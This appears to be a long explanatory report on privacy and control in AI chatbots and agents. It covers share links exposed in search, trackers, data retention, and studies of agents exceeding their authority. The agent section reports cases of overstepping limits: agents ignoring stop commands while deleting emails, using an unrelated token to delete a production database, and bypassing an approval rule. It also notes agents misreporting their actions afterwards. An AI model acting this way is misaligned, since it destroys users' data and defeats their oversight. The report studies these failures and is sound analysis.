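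A person who uses Attribution Shield to hide their own situation may get advice that doesn't fit it, and this figure doesn't measure that risk. The researchers used an automatic comparison to check whether the new wording kept the original meaning, and they report no test with users.

Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that make a chatbot check whether a memory is still valid, permitted and useful before mentioning it, and sometimes ask first. Two AI models compared 400 pairs of answers and picked those written with the instructions more often than the ordinary ones, by 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models tested. No people judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that users would like them better.

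Xu and colleagues tested a remedy called FENCE, which lets users choose categories of information that a chatbot should not remember. FENCE checks every conversation for those categories. If it finds a match, the chatbot can still use the information in the current chat, but FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. Fifteen people tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary controls for deleting memories afterwards. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and had a clearer idea of what the chatbot would remember when using it.

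This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each session lasted about an hour and used an invented scenario, and every participant had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something. People who welcome chatbot memory, like some of those Taheri and colleagues interviewed, might react differently. FENCE protects all 15 categories by default, and its health category includes disability. A blind user who mentioned a screen reader might therefore have to mention it again in every new chat or switch off protection for all their health information.

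## How do private conversations reach people the user did not expect?

Conversations with a chatbot can reach strangers, advertising companies, the provider's staff and other software, often without the user noticing. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to explain why people object to this even when they have agreed to the terms. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting where the information was shared.

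*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists five things that define a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the norm for passing it on. Suppose a caterer asks a chatbot whether a stomach complaint means she should stop handling food, and code on the chatbot's website passes the topic of her question to an advertising company. The company is a recipient she did not expect.

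| | What the caterer expects | What the advertising code does |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The caterer | The chatbot's website |
| Recipient | The chatbot and its provider | An advertising company |
| Subject | The caterer | The caterer |
| Type of information | Symptoms | Symptoms, perhaps with her email address |
| Norm | In confidence, to get an answer | Under the terms of service, to measure or target adverts |

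The caterer's symptoms are the same in both columns, but the sender, the recipient and the norm have changed. The terms may allow this, but her expectations come from dealing with doctors and pharmacists. If she asked a pharmacist the same question, she might expect the pharmacist to consult a doctor, but not to tell an advertiser. She may not even consider her symptoms secret, and might tell her kitchen staff about them herself.

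Tran and colleagues tested which parts of an information flow affect how appropriate people find it. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared their conversations with another organisation. Ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company, or on whether the purpose was research or advertising, which is surprising given the theory. Ratings were lower when nobody had told users about the data collection, but only by about 4 points out of 100. The average rating was low, at 37.6. Perhaps participants thought that any transfer out of the chat had already broken the norm, so the recipient hardly mattered.

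### Share links that turn up in search results

When a user shares a chat by link, the provider puts a copy on a web page that people can open without a password. Strangers are unlikely to guess the address, but search engines find pages by following links, so the chat can appear in search results if somebody posts its address in public.

In 2025 ChatGPT also let users offer shared chats to search engines directly. The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* describes a small checkbox for making a chat "discoverable", with the text "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these chats on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). The chats didn't directly identify the users, but several contained details that could help identify them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Tran and colleagues cite another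 report of chats that exposed passport numbers and medical records. Users presumably meant to publish some of the 4,500 chats. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July 2025.

A similar exposure affected Claude a year later, in July 2026, when Reddit users found at least 200 shared Claude chats on Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* describes some of the personal information in them. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which runs Claude, said it had not given search engines a list of chats and that the links became discoverable only after users posted them publicly. The exposure is well documented, but this explanation comes from Anthropic itself.

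Claude's share button warned that anyone with the link could see the chat but did not mention search engines, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report. The shared chats that appeared in Google's results soon disappeared, but by then people had saved and circulated many of them, and similar chats had appeared in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo.

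### Trackers on chatbot websites

Many chatbot websites contain trackers, small programs from other companies that record how people use a page, for statistics or advertising. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026. Twenty-one (counting two modes of the site iAsk separately) sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact words.

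Most of these leaks come from the titles that make old chats easier to find. After the user's first message, the chatbot writes a short title for the conversation, such as "Stomach illness and food handling", and the website uses it as the page title. Trackers routinely collect page titles, which on a shopping site would reveal little more than an interest in a product such as running shoes. When the user returns to an old conversation, the tracker records a visit to a new page and sends its title to the tracking company.

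Some trackers collect more than a conversation's title. Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay what visitors did, reads the text on the page. On two sites, it captured the user's question before the conversation had a title. You.com put the question in the page's web address, where several trackers could read it. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

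Trackers can often connect a conversation to a named person. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and for eight of them, the same company received both. The chatbot AI Lawyer put the conversation title and the email address in the same message to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Some websites convert the address into a code first, but the same address always produces the same code, so a tracking company can still recognise the person on other sites.

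For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company, though often only the conversation's address or identifier. Three sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity. Claude's website sent a keyword from the question, along with the user's name and email address, to Intercom, which supplies its customer-support window. Intercom is not an advertiser, and Anthropic's privacy policy is among the more specific ones about who receives data, but users would probably still not expect a customer-support firm to receive details of their health questions.

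Both research teams used test accounts and recorded what left the browser, so they can't show what the recipients did with the data. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, and users who refuse may expose less. They report that ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that were collecting conversation titles. Class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity allege that trackers passed on users' conversations. The claims are still unproven, although Bekos and colleagues did observe titles of ChatGPT conversations reaching Meta.

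Providers also have a growing financial reason to track users. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot now both show adverts, and advertisers want to know who sees them and what those viewers do next.

### Reviewers, training, leaks and legal demands

Conversations can also reach people through the provider's own copies. Staff or contractors read some chats to check the quality of answers or investigate misuse. According to a lawyer's newsletter, *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026), Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours even if the user has turned off activity history. If a human has already reviewed a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it. Google separates the reviewed copy from the user's account, but a chat about a sick caterer in a small town could still identify her.

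Providers also use chats to train new models. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all say they do this, and that users can change settings to turn off some features. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't know what personal details the companies remove before training. A model can memorise passages from its training data, even though it doesn't keep each conversation as a separate file. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) cites experiments in which malicious prompts made models repeat sensitive information. These experiments show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often one user's chat reaches another user this way.

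Providers can expose stored conversations by accident when their security fails. According to Tran and colleagues, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in December 2024. Anyone who finds the address of storage left open like this can read the chats without breaking in. Users may not forgive such carelessness if they react as Martin's participants did to hacked websites.

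Courts and police can demand conversations from a provider, but only ones it still has. Deleting a chat may not protect the user, because providers say they may keep flagged chats longer for legal purposes.

### Data kept after disconnection

An assistant may also keep copies of data from services that the user has since disconnected. Instinct, an AI personal assistant that was open only to invited testers in August 2026, connects to people's email, calendars and other accounts. Claire Vo, founder of an AI product, reported that Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from Google.

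AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* describes an assistant, Instinct, that had copied a user's emails into its own store so that it could search them later. Disconnecting her Gmail account did not remove those copies. The newest copied emails reportedly dated from before the disconnection, and there is no confirmation that Instinct could still access the account afterwards.

Another tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct would not delete its records of his Gmail until the company added a tool for this after public complaints. His account appears in *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, so it is weaker evidence than the incident report. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that testers had also objected to terms giving the company a broad, perpetual licence to train models on their material.

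Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised days after Vo's report, users can disconnect Google in the settings, but to remove data Instinct has already collected, they must request deletion or delete their Instinct account. The company says it does not train models on data it receives from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Users can opt out of future training on other data, but the company may keep using models it has already trained on their information.

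### What users know and do

Many people already doubt that their conversations are private. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues rated their agreement that chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private at an average of 40, on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

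Few users seem to get their expectations from privacy policies. For *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruiting them mainly through social media and acquaintances. Participants were younger and better educated than the general population. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.38 for reviewing privacy policies or terms of service and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, though probably fewer actually do.

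Ali and colleagues examined about 2.5 million posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024, and found that only 1.2% were about security or privacy. Of those posts, 43.7% expressed concern about what data companies collect and why, 22.5% about how they use it and 9.5% about how long they keep it. Some users took precautions, while others thought the benefits outweighed the risks or felt that sharing data was unavoidable.

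People who expect little privacy, like those in these results, should be harder to shock, though a particular exposure can still surprise them. The caterer might assume that the provider keeps her chats and still be horrified to find one on Google. Gumusel and colleagues asked about privacy policies and data handling in general, not about share links or trackers, so their survey can't show how many people would be surprised.

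### Did users agree to this?

In a statement published by Search Engine Land after the ChatGPT exposure, OpenAI pointed out that users had to choose a chat and then tick a box before search engines could list it. The text under the box did mention web searches, so this defence is reasonable, though limited.

The design still gave users reason to expect more limited sharing. CPO Magazine compares a share link to a link to a Google Doc, which people normally send to a few colleagues. A user sending a chat to her sister might have thought that "discoverable" would help her sister find it. OpenAI concluded that the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". In *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, an Ars Technica story reposted on the Link mailing list, the philosopher Carissa Véliz criticises the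 experiment itself, saying that technology companies try things out on the public and wait to see whether anybody complains.

The defence that users agreed to the data collection is much weaker for trackers, because some privacy policies did not disclose what the data could reveal or who received it. Bekos and colleagues found that policies described the collection of page views and clicks, but did not disclose that, on a chatbot, this data can reveal what the user is asking about. Several policies said the company did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on the same websites were collecting information about conversations. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients of data in their policies but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations.

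Bekos and colleagues suggest that providers may not fully understand what the trackers on their own websites collect. If so, these leaks are a failure of ability more than of integrity. Either way, the advertising company receives the user's symptoms, and she cannot easily tell which kind of failure was responsible.

Agreement also covers only the person who gives it. When the caterer asks for help with a letter to a former employee, the letter is partly about him, and he never accepted the chatbot's terms. The same is true of everyone who had written to Claire Vo.

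### Keeping conversations where users expect them

Private defaults could prevent much of the tracking. Seven of the chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested had a private or temporary mode, and the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity reach an outside company in those sessions. They tried only one question in each, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Private modes usually also turn off saved history and memory, which many people want to keep. Providers could instead keep ordinary chats but give their pages neutral titles and hide the text from trackers. Such fixes can be simple. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, fixed its leak by changing the tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues contacted it.

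Plainer wording when people share a chat would help some users. A button could say "Anyone may be able to find this page through Google" instead of "discoverable". But ChatGPT's checkbox already mentioned web searches, and people often skip small text. Links that expire or open only for invited people would depend less on users reading carefully, though an invited person could still copy the chat.

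If a provider deletes conversations sooner, a hacker, reviewer or court can obtain fewer of them. Earlier deletion doesn't stop trackers, which may send a conversation's title as soon as it appears, or remove copies that strangers have saved. Exceptions also limit the benefit. For example, Google may keep reviewed Gemini chats for three years.

Running the model on the user's own phone or computer offers stronger protection, because questions don't have to leave the device. Tran and colleagues note that some organisations in medicine and journalism have adopted open models, which they can run themselves, to avoid risking patients' or clients' data. But a phone can run only a much smaller model than a data centre can, and anything that needs a web search still leaves the device. Duck.ai offers a compromise by removing users' internet addresses before passing their questions to the companies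 whose models it uses. But those companies still receive the words, and the caterer's question might identify her by itself.

Disconnecting a service could delete the stored copies by default, with an option to keep them for users who plan to reconnect. The tool that Instinct reportedly added suggests providers can build this quickly once users complain. But deletion can't easily remove what a model has already learned, and users couldn't check that the copies were gone, just as they can't with deleted memories.

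## Why do AI agents take actions nobody authorised, and do permission controls stop them?

Summer Yue leads work at Meta on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, the agent that the computer science students tested, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) quotes her account and describes a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 and 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

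Yue had used the same routine on a small practice inbox for weeks, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her admitting that this made her overconfident. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But the commands in the screenshot refer to trashing mail, and email services usually keep trashed mail for a while, so she may have been able to recover some of it.

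Two months later an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a Claude model running in the coding program Cursor, was working on a test copy of the system when it found that some login details didn't match. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

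The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same place. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

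The evidence for a third case is much weaker. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) describes a user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that the screenshots are unverified and that no independent evidence confirms the message was sent. The online outrage is evidence of how people would judge such an act, whether or not it happened.

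### How an ordinary task goes too far

Neither the inbox nor the database case involved a hacker. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They used these cases and earlier research to identify 14 pressures that can lead an agent to overstep. Only two involve malicious instructions from outsiders, and the rest can arise in everyday work.

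One common cause is a request that doesn't say how far the agent should go. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. Most people would take "find" as a request for information, but finding something is also the first step in buying it.

An agent can also lose a clear instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. If she is right, the model kept clearing the inbox with no remaining instruction that ruled out deleting emails.

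Yue wasn't certain of this explanation. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. Perhaps the software held them back from the model until a batch of commands had finished, but that is a guess.

Other agents do work that is related to the task but that nobody requested. An agent asked to sort messages, for example, may reply to an urgent one. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's own work folder. The agent searched other folders, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing the task.

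Obstacles can also lead an agent to act without authorisation when a forbidden shortcut is quicker than the permitted route. At PocketOS, the agent could have reported the mismatched login details and waited, but it deleted the volume to try to fix the problem.

Existing permissions make all of these errors more dangerous. Crane had created the token to manage PocketOS's web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's high level of access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours, according to Wang and colleagues.

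*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that ordinary access tokens suit agents badly because they fix in advance what a piece of software may do. This works for a program with a short, known list of actions, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes and may use a token in a way nobody had considered.

In both the inbox and the database cases, the owner had also set limits in words. Yue had told the agent to wait, and Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands. But as Wang and colleagues put it, a ban typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others, so the agent can still break it. When OpenClaw apologised to Yue, it wrote that it had saved a rule in its memory to get approval before acting. A saved rule should last longer than a line in a long conversation, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow.

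### How often agents overstep when tempted

To measure this behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in simulated settings such as email, shopping, finance and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then reports the right fix.

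The researchers made sure an agent could finish every task without overstepping, but they did not block unauthorised actions. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Running every task once in each of the 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs.

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program. Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. Every task they tested is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a pressure to overstep that most everyday requests lack.

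The benchmark could also miss some overreach, because it counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list and the runs lasted about five minutes at most. The results are therefore more useful for comparing agents and situations than for estimating how often an ordinary user will have a problem.

Across the 24 combinations, how often agents finished their tasks did not correlate with how often they stayed within their authority. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed and in 19.7% of those they didn't (the second figure is calculated from the published counts). Users can therefore learn little from an agent's results about whether it stayed within the request.

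More reasoning didn't help overall either. The average rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but two of the models changed in opposite directions. With more effort, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Agents also didn't seem to hold back much when the consequences were worse. In 91 pairs of similar tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the material contained hidden malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers may have trained their models more to resist attacks than to respect the limits of a vague request.

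A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent will behave next time. The researchers ran every agent three times on each of 30 of the tasks. Agents finished without overstepping in 75.7% of runs, but did so in all three runs for only 63.6% of agent-task pairs. Yue's weeks of success with a practice inbox were even weaker evidence, because that inbox never became large enough to cause the problem she later met.

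Asking the user seems to help. Agents that asked a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may prevent overreach, or agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. In 68.4% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, the first question came after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it.

The simulated user in these tests was also much less willing than real users to approve proposed actions. It was a language model instructed to refuse any action that the task didn't authorise.

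### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well permission prompts protect users. These prompts ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The 113 participants were American residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel to an airport and tidying up after the trip. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

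The study compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model reviewed each action and either allowed it or passed it to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

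Standing rules blocked the least overreach, even though they let people decide calmly and in advance. Participants with standing rules blocked about 40% of it, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those with automated review. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second gap is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three designs let most of the necessary actions through.

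The main reason is that most rules only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

Participants in the automated group also made these decisions themselves, because the reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to them. Approval rates can therefore be compared across the designs:

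| Action beyond the task | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rule set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
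| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the last column, the participants who got a prompt about reading messages may have been more permissive to begin with, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get one. But this can't account for the whole difference. Even if every action that a rule settled automatically counts as one the participant would have refused, the 133 approvals still make up 54% of the 245 overreach actions in this group, which is a higher rate than in either of the others.

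Approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts without much thought because they have seen so many, doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants who were asked to approve every action answered 18 prompts and were the least likely to approve overreach, while those with standing rules answered about 11. Fatigue may still be a serious problem over weeks of real use, but the session lasted only about 11 minutes, including questionnaires, which is too short to show it. People who had written rules may instead have assumed that any action they were still asked about was probably acceptable. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is untested.

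The experiment has other limits. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and people might refuse more often if they were. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the standing-rules group, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The result was similar among the 94 people who were originally assigned at random, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

### What an approval is worth

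An action may not count as unauthorised if a participant approved it. Yan classified actions by whether the original tasks required them, not by whether people wanted them. Most participants in every group let the agent call the airport, presumably because they thought it would be useful. Some of what Yan counted as weaker protection may therefore be help that people were glad to accept.

Other approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the simulated day, they had described how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions. In the group with standing rules, prompts later appeared for 56 overreach actions that the participant had said the agent should never take. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but if people's answers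 depend this much on when they are asked, one click is weak evidence of a considered decision.

Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" as their rule for private information, while 23 chose "ask". Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. But participants couldn't have known what the agent would attempt, and ruling out a whole category in advance might have seemed rash. "Ask" doesn't set a limit, though it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options. It lets people put off the decision until the agent is waiting and the action may seem reasonable.

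Participants didn't notice the difference in protection. They reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the alternatives. A provider that relied on satisfaction surveys could conclude that its permission system worked well even though users were approving most of the overreach.

A permission prompt can also protect the provider's reputation more than it protects the user. If the agent posts the caterer's travel plans without asking, she can blame the agent or the provider, but if it asks and she absent-mindedly clicks "allow", she has agreed to the post. She will then have less reason to feel the regret that students felt about an email sent without a preview, even though the information is just as public. This does not settle whether her click also shifts legal responsibility.

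### Limits that don't depend on an answer

Some controls limit what an agent can do regardless of what the user clicks. The most direct is narrow access, which would probably have prevented both documented accidents without requiring the owners to answer a question. Yue wanted suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read emails but not to delete them. A token that worked only for web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

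Ibrahim and Li propose going further, with permissions that expire, apply only in certain circumstances and become narrower each time one agent passes work to another. For example, an employee might let an agent read her email only while it operates inside the company's network. Such rules would make it harder for an agent like Kiro to inherit all of an engineer's permissions.

The main drawback of narrow permissions is that they take effort to set up and sometimes block useful work. It is also difficult to match the consequences people think about, such as spending or deleting, to technical tools with obscure names. Yan built a system that used a language model to sort tools into everyday categories. In a test of 120 tools, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user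 reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised mistaken blocks to 7%. Yan concludes that the system isn't reliable enough to serve as a security barrier by itself.

Being able to undo an action helps when an agent turns out to have too much access. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but the agent in the PocketOS deletion used a different route that had no such delay. Railway then added the same 48-hour period to that route, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the change should prevent an overeager agent from permanently deleting data with a single command.

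Providers can't add an undo option for every action, because reversing an action depends on what it left intact. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that deleted an entire section of a user's drive while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system could do, and couldn't restore the person's place. Yan suggests a short countdown before some actions so that users have time to cancel. This could work for an email if the user is watching during the countdown.

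Previews are more useful when the user needs to judge the content. If the caterer could read the supplier email before it went out, she could correct the price or soften a sentence. But a preview helps only if the user reads it carefully. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and participants still approved 40% to 67% of the overreach. Previews also become less practical as an agent does more at once, because few people would check a list of 200 emails line by line.

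For actions that destroy data, Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot give itself, such as typing the name of the volume or replying to a text message. The extra effort might make people stop and think. Requiring confirmation would also have interrupted the agent at PocketOS, which could delete the volume on its own. Users would accept this step before deleting a database, but probably not before deleting every unwanted newsletter.

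A spending limit caps the size of a loss but doesn't stop an agent from overreaching. A $50 limit would have let Operator buy the eggs, and a $10 limit set to prevent that would block most legitimate purchases. Limits that also depend on the shop or the purpose might work better. Yan suggests testing more specific rules like these, which the experiment didn't include.

A stop button must cut off the agent's access or shut down the program, not just send the model another message. Yue's agent received several clear messages and carried on. Wang and colleagues found the same problem at an Australian telecommunications company, where an automated system kept mistakenly sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. Even a stop button that works helps only if someone has time to press it, and at PocketOS Crane would have had nine seconds.

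Action logs come last in this sequence because they record what has already happened. In one incident Wang and colleagues describe, somebody tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. A log can still help a user notice overreach they would otherwise miss, work out what to reverse and decide whether to keep using the agent. It is also better evidence than the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent that deleted the volume why it had done so, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it after the event, and agents' accounts of their work are often wrong.

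### The price of asking

Approving every action gave the best protection in Yan's experiment, but an agent that asks about everything saves its user little work. Participants in that group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so a large share of the prompts were useful, but that share would surely be much smaller in ordinary use.

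If one action in a hundred went beyond the request (an invented figure), the caterer would spend about 13 minutes answering 100 prompts, at eight seconds each, to see one unauthorised action. If she refused such actions 60% of the time, like the participants who reviewed each action individually, she would spend about 22 minutes for each one she stopped. This assumes that she reads the last prompt as carefully as the first, which is unlikely.

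Asking only about important actions would take far less time. If ten of the 100 actions sent, spent or deleted something, prompts for those ten would take just over a minute. Users seem to want roughly this, since the students who tried OpenClaw mainly wanted it to ask about the email. Experienced users also considered a needless question a small fault, so providers can ask somewhat more often than necessary.

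Selective prompts can fail too, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions matter. A system that requires approval only for sending, spending and deleting would let an agent read private messages without asking. Wang and colleagues also found cases in which an agent skipped an approval step, or in which the one action that needed approval had no such step.

Replacing questions with fixed limits avoids some of these problems. If the caterer's agent could save emails to her drafts folder but had no permission to send them, it would never need to ask about sending. She would have to send each email herself, but an agent that misread "draft" as "send" could only leave an extra message in the folder.

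## What happens when a chatbot refuses, switches models or bans a user without saying why?

Providers limit what users can get from a chatbot, and they don't always say when or why. The one-line refusal the caterer received is the simplest case. A provider can also pass her request to a different model or suspend her account. Another company can use a chatbot to decide something about her, such as whether she gets a refund.

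| Decision | Who decides | What the user sees | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The model or a separate filter | A short refusal | Which of them refused, and under what rule |
| Switched model | Routing software that applies the provider's rules | An answer, sometimes with a notice | The switch itself, or what triggered it |
| Suspended account | Automated checks or the provider's staff | An error message or a loss of access | The message that caused it |
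| Denied refund | A company that uses the chatbot | The outcome | The chatbot's part in it, and the information it used |

Air Canada's chatbot gave the passenger the wrong advice, but the airline itself refused the refund. If a supplier's chatbot rejected the caterer's claim for a broken oven, she might not know whether a person had read the claim.

### Why the process matters

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process behind a decision, as distinct from the outcome. In experiments with simulated legal disputes in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker found that people considered a procedure fairer when they could present their side, even if they lost. Later researchers added other conditions, including consistent rules, honest reasons and a way to correct mistakes.

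One explanation is that people treat the process as evidence about whoever made the decision. If the caterer knows the rule and can reply, she has less reason to suspect bias or a hidden motive. But most of this research concerns courts, police and employers, where people have more at stake than in most conversations with a chatbot.

### ChatGPT's model switches in September 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a request, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

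TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that, by the end of the month, many paying users were furious that ChatGPT was moving them off the model they had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. He said ChatGPT could switch models for a single message and would tell users which one was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder points out that this is much broader than acute distress.

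OpenAI had announced the policy in advance but did not promise to notify users of each switch. Users would think to ask only if they already suspected one. According to the 3 October entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed which model received these conversations but not how it told users about a switch.

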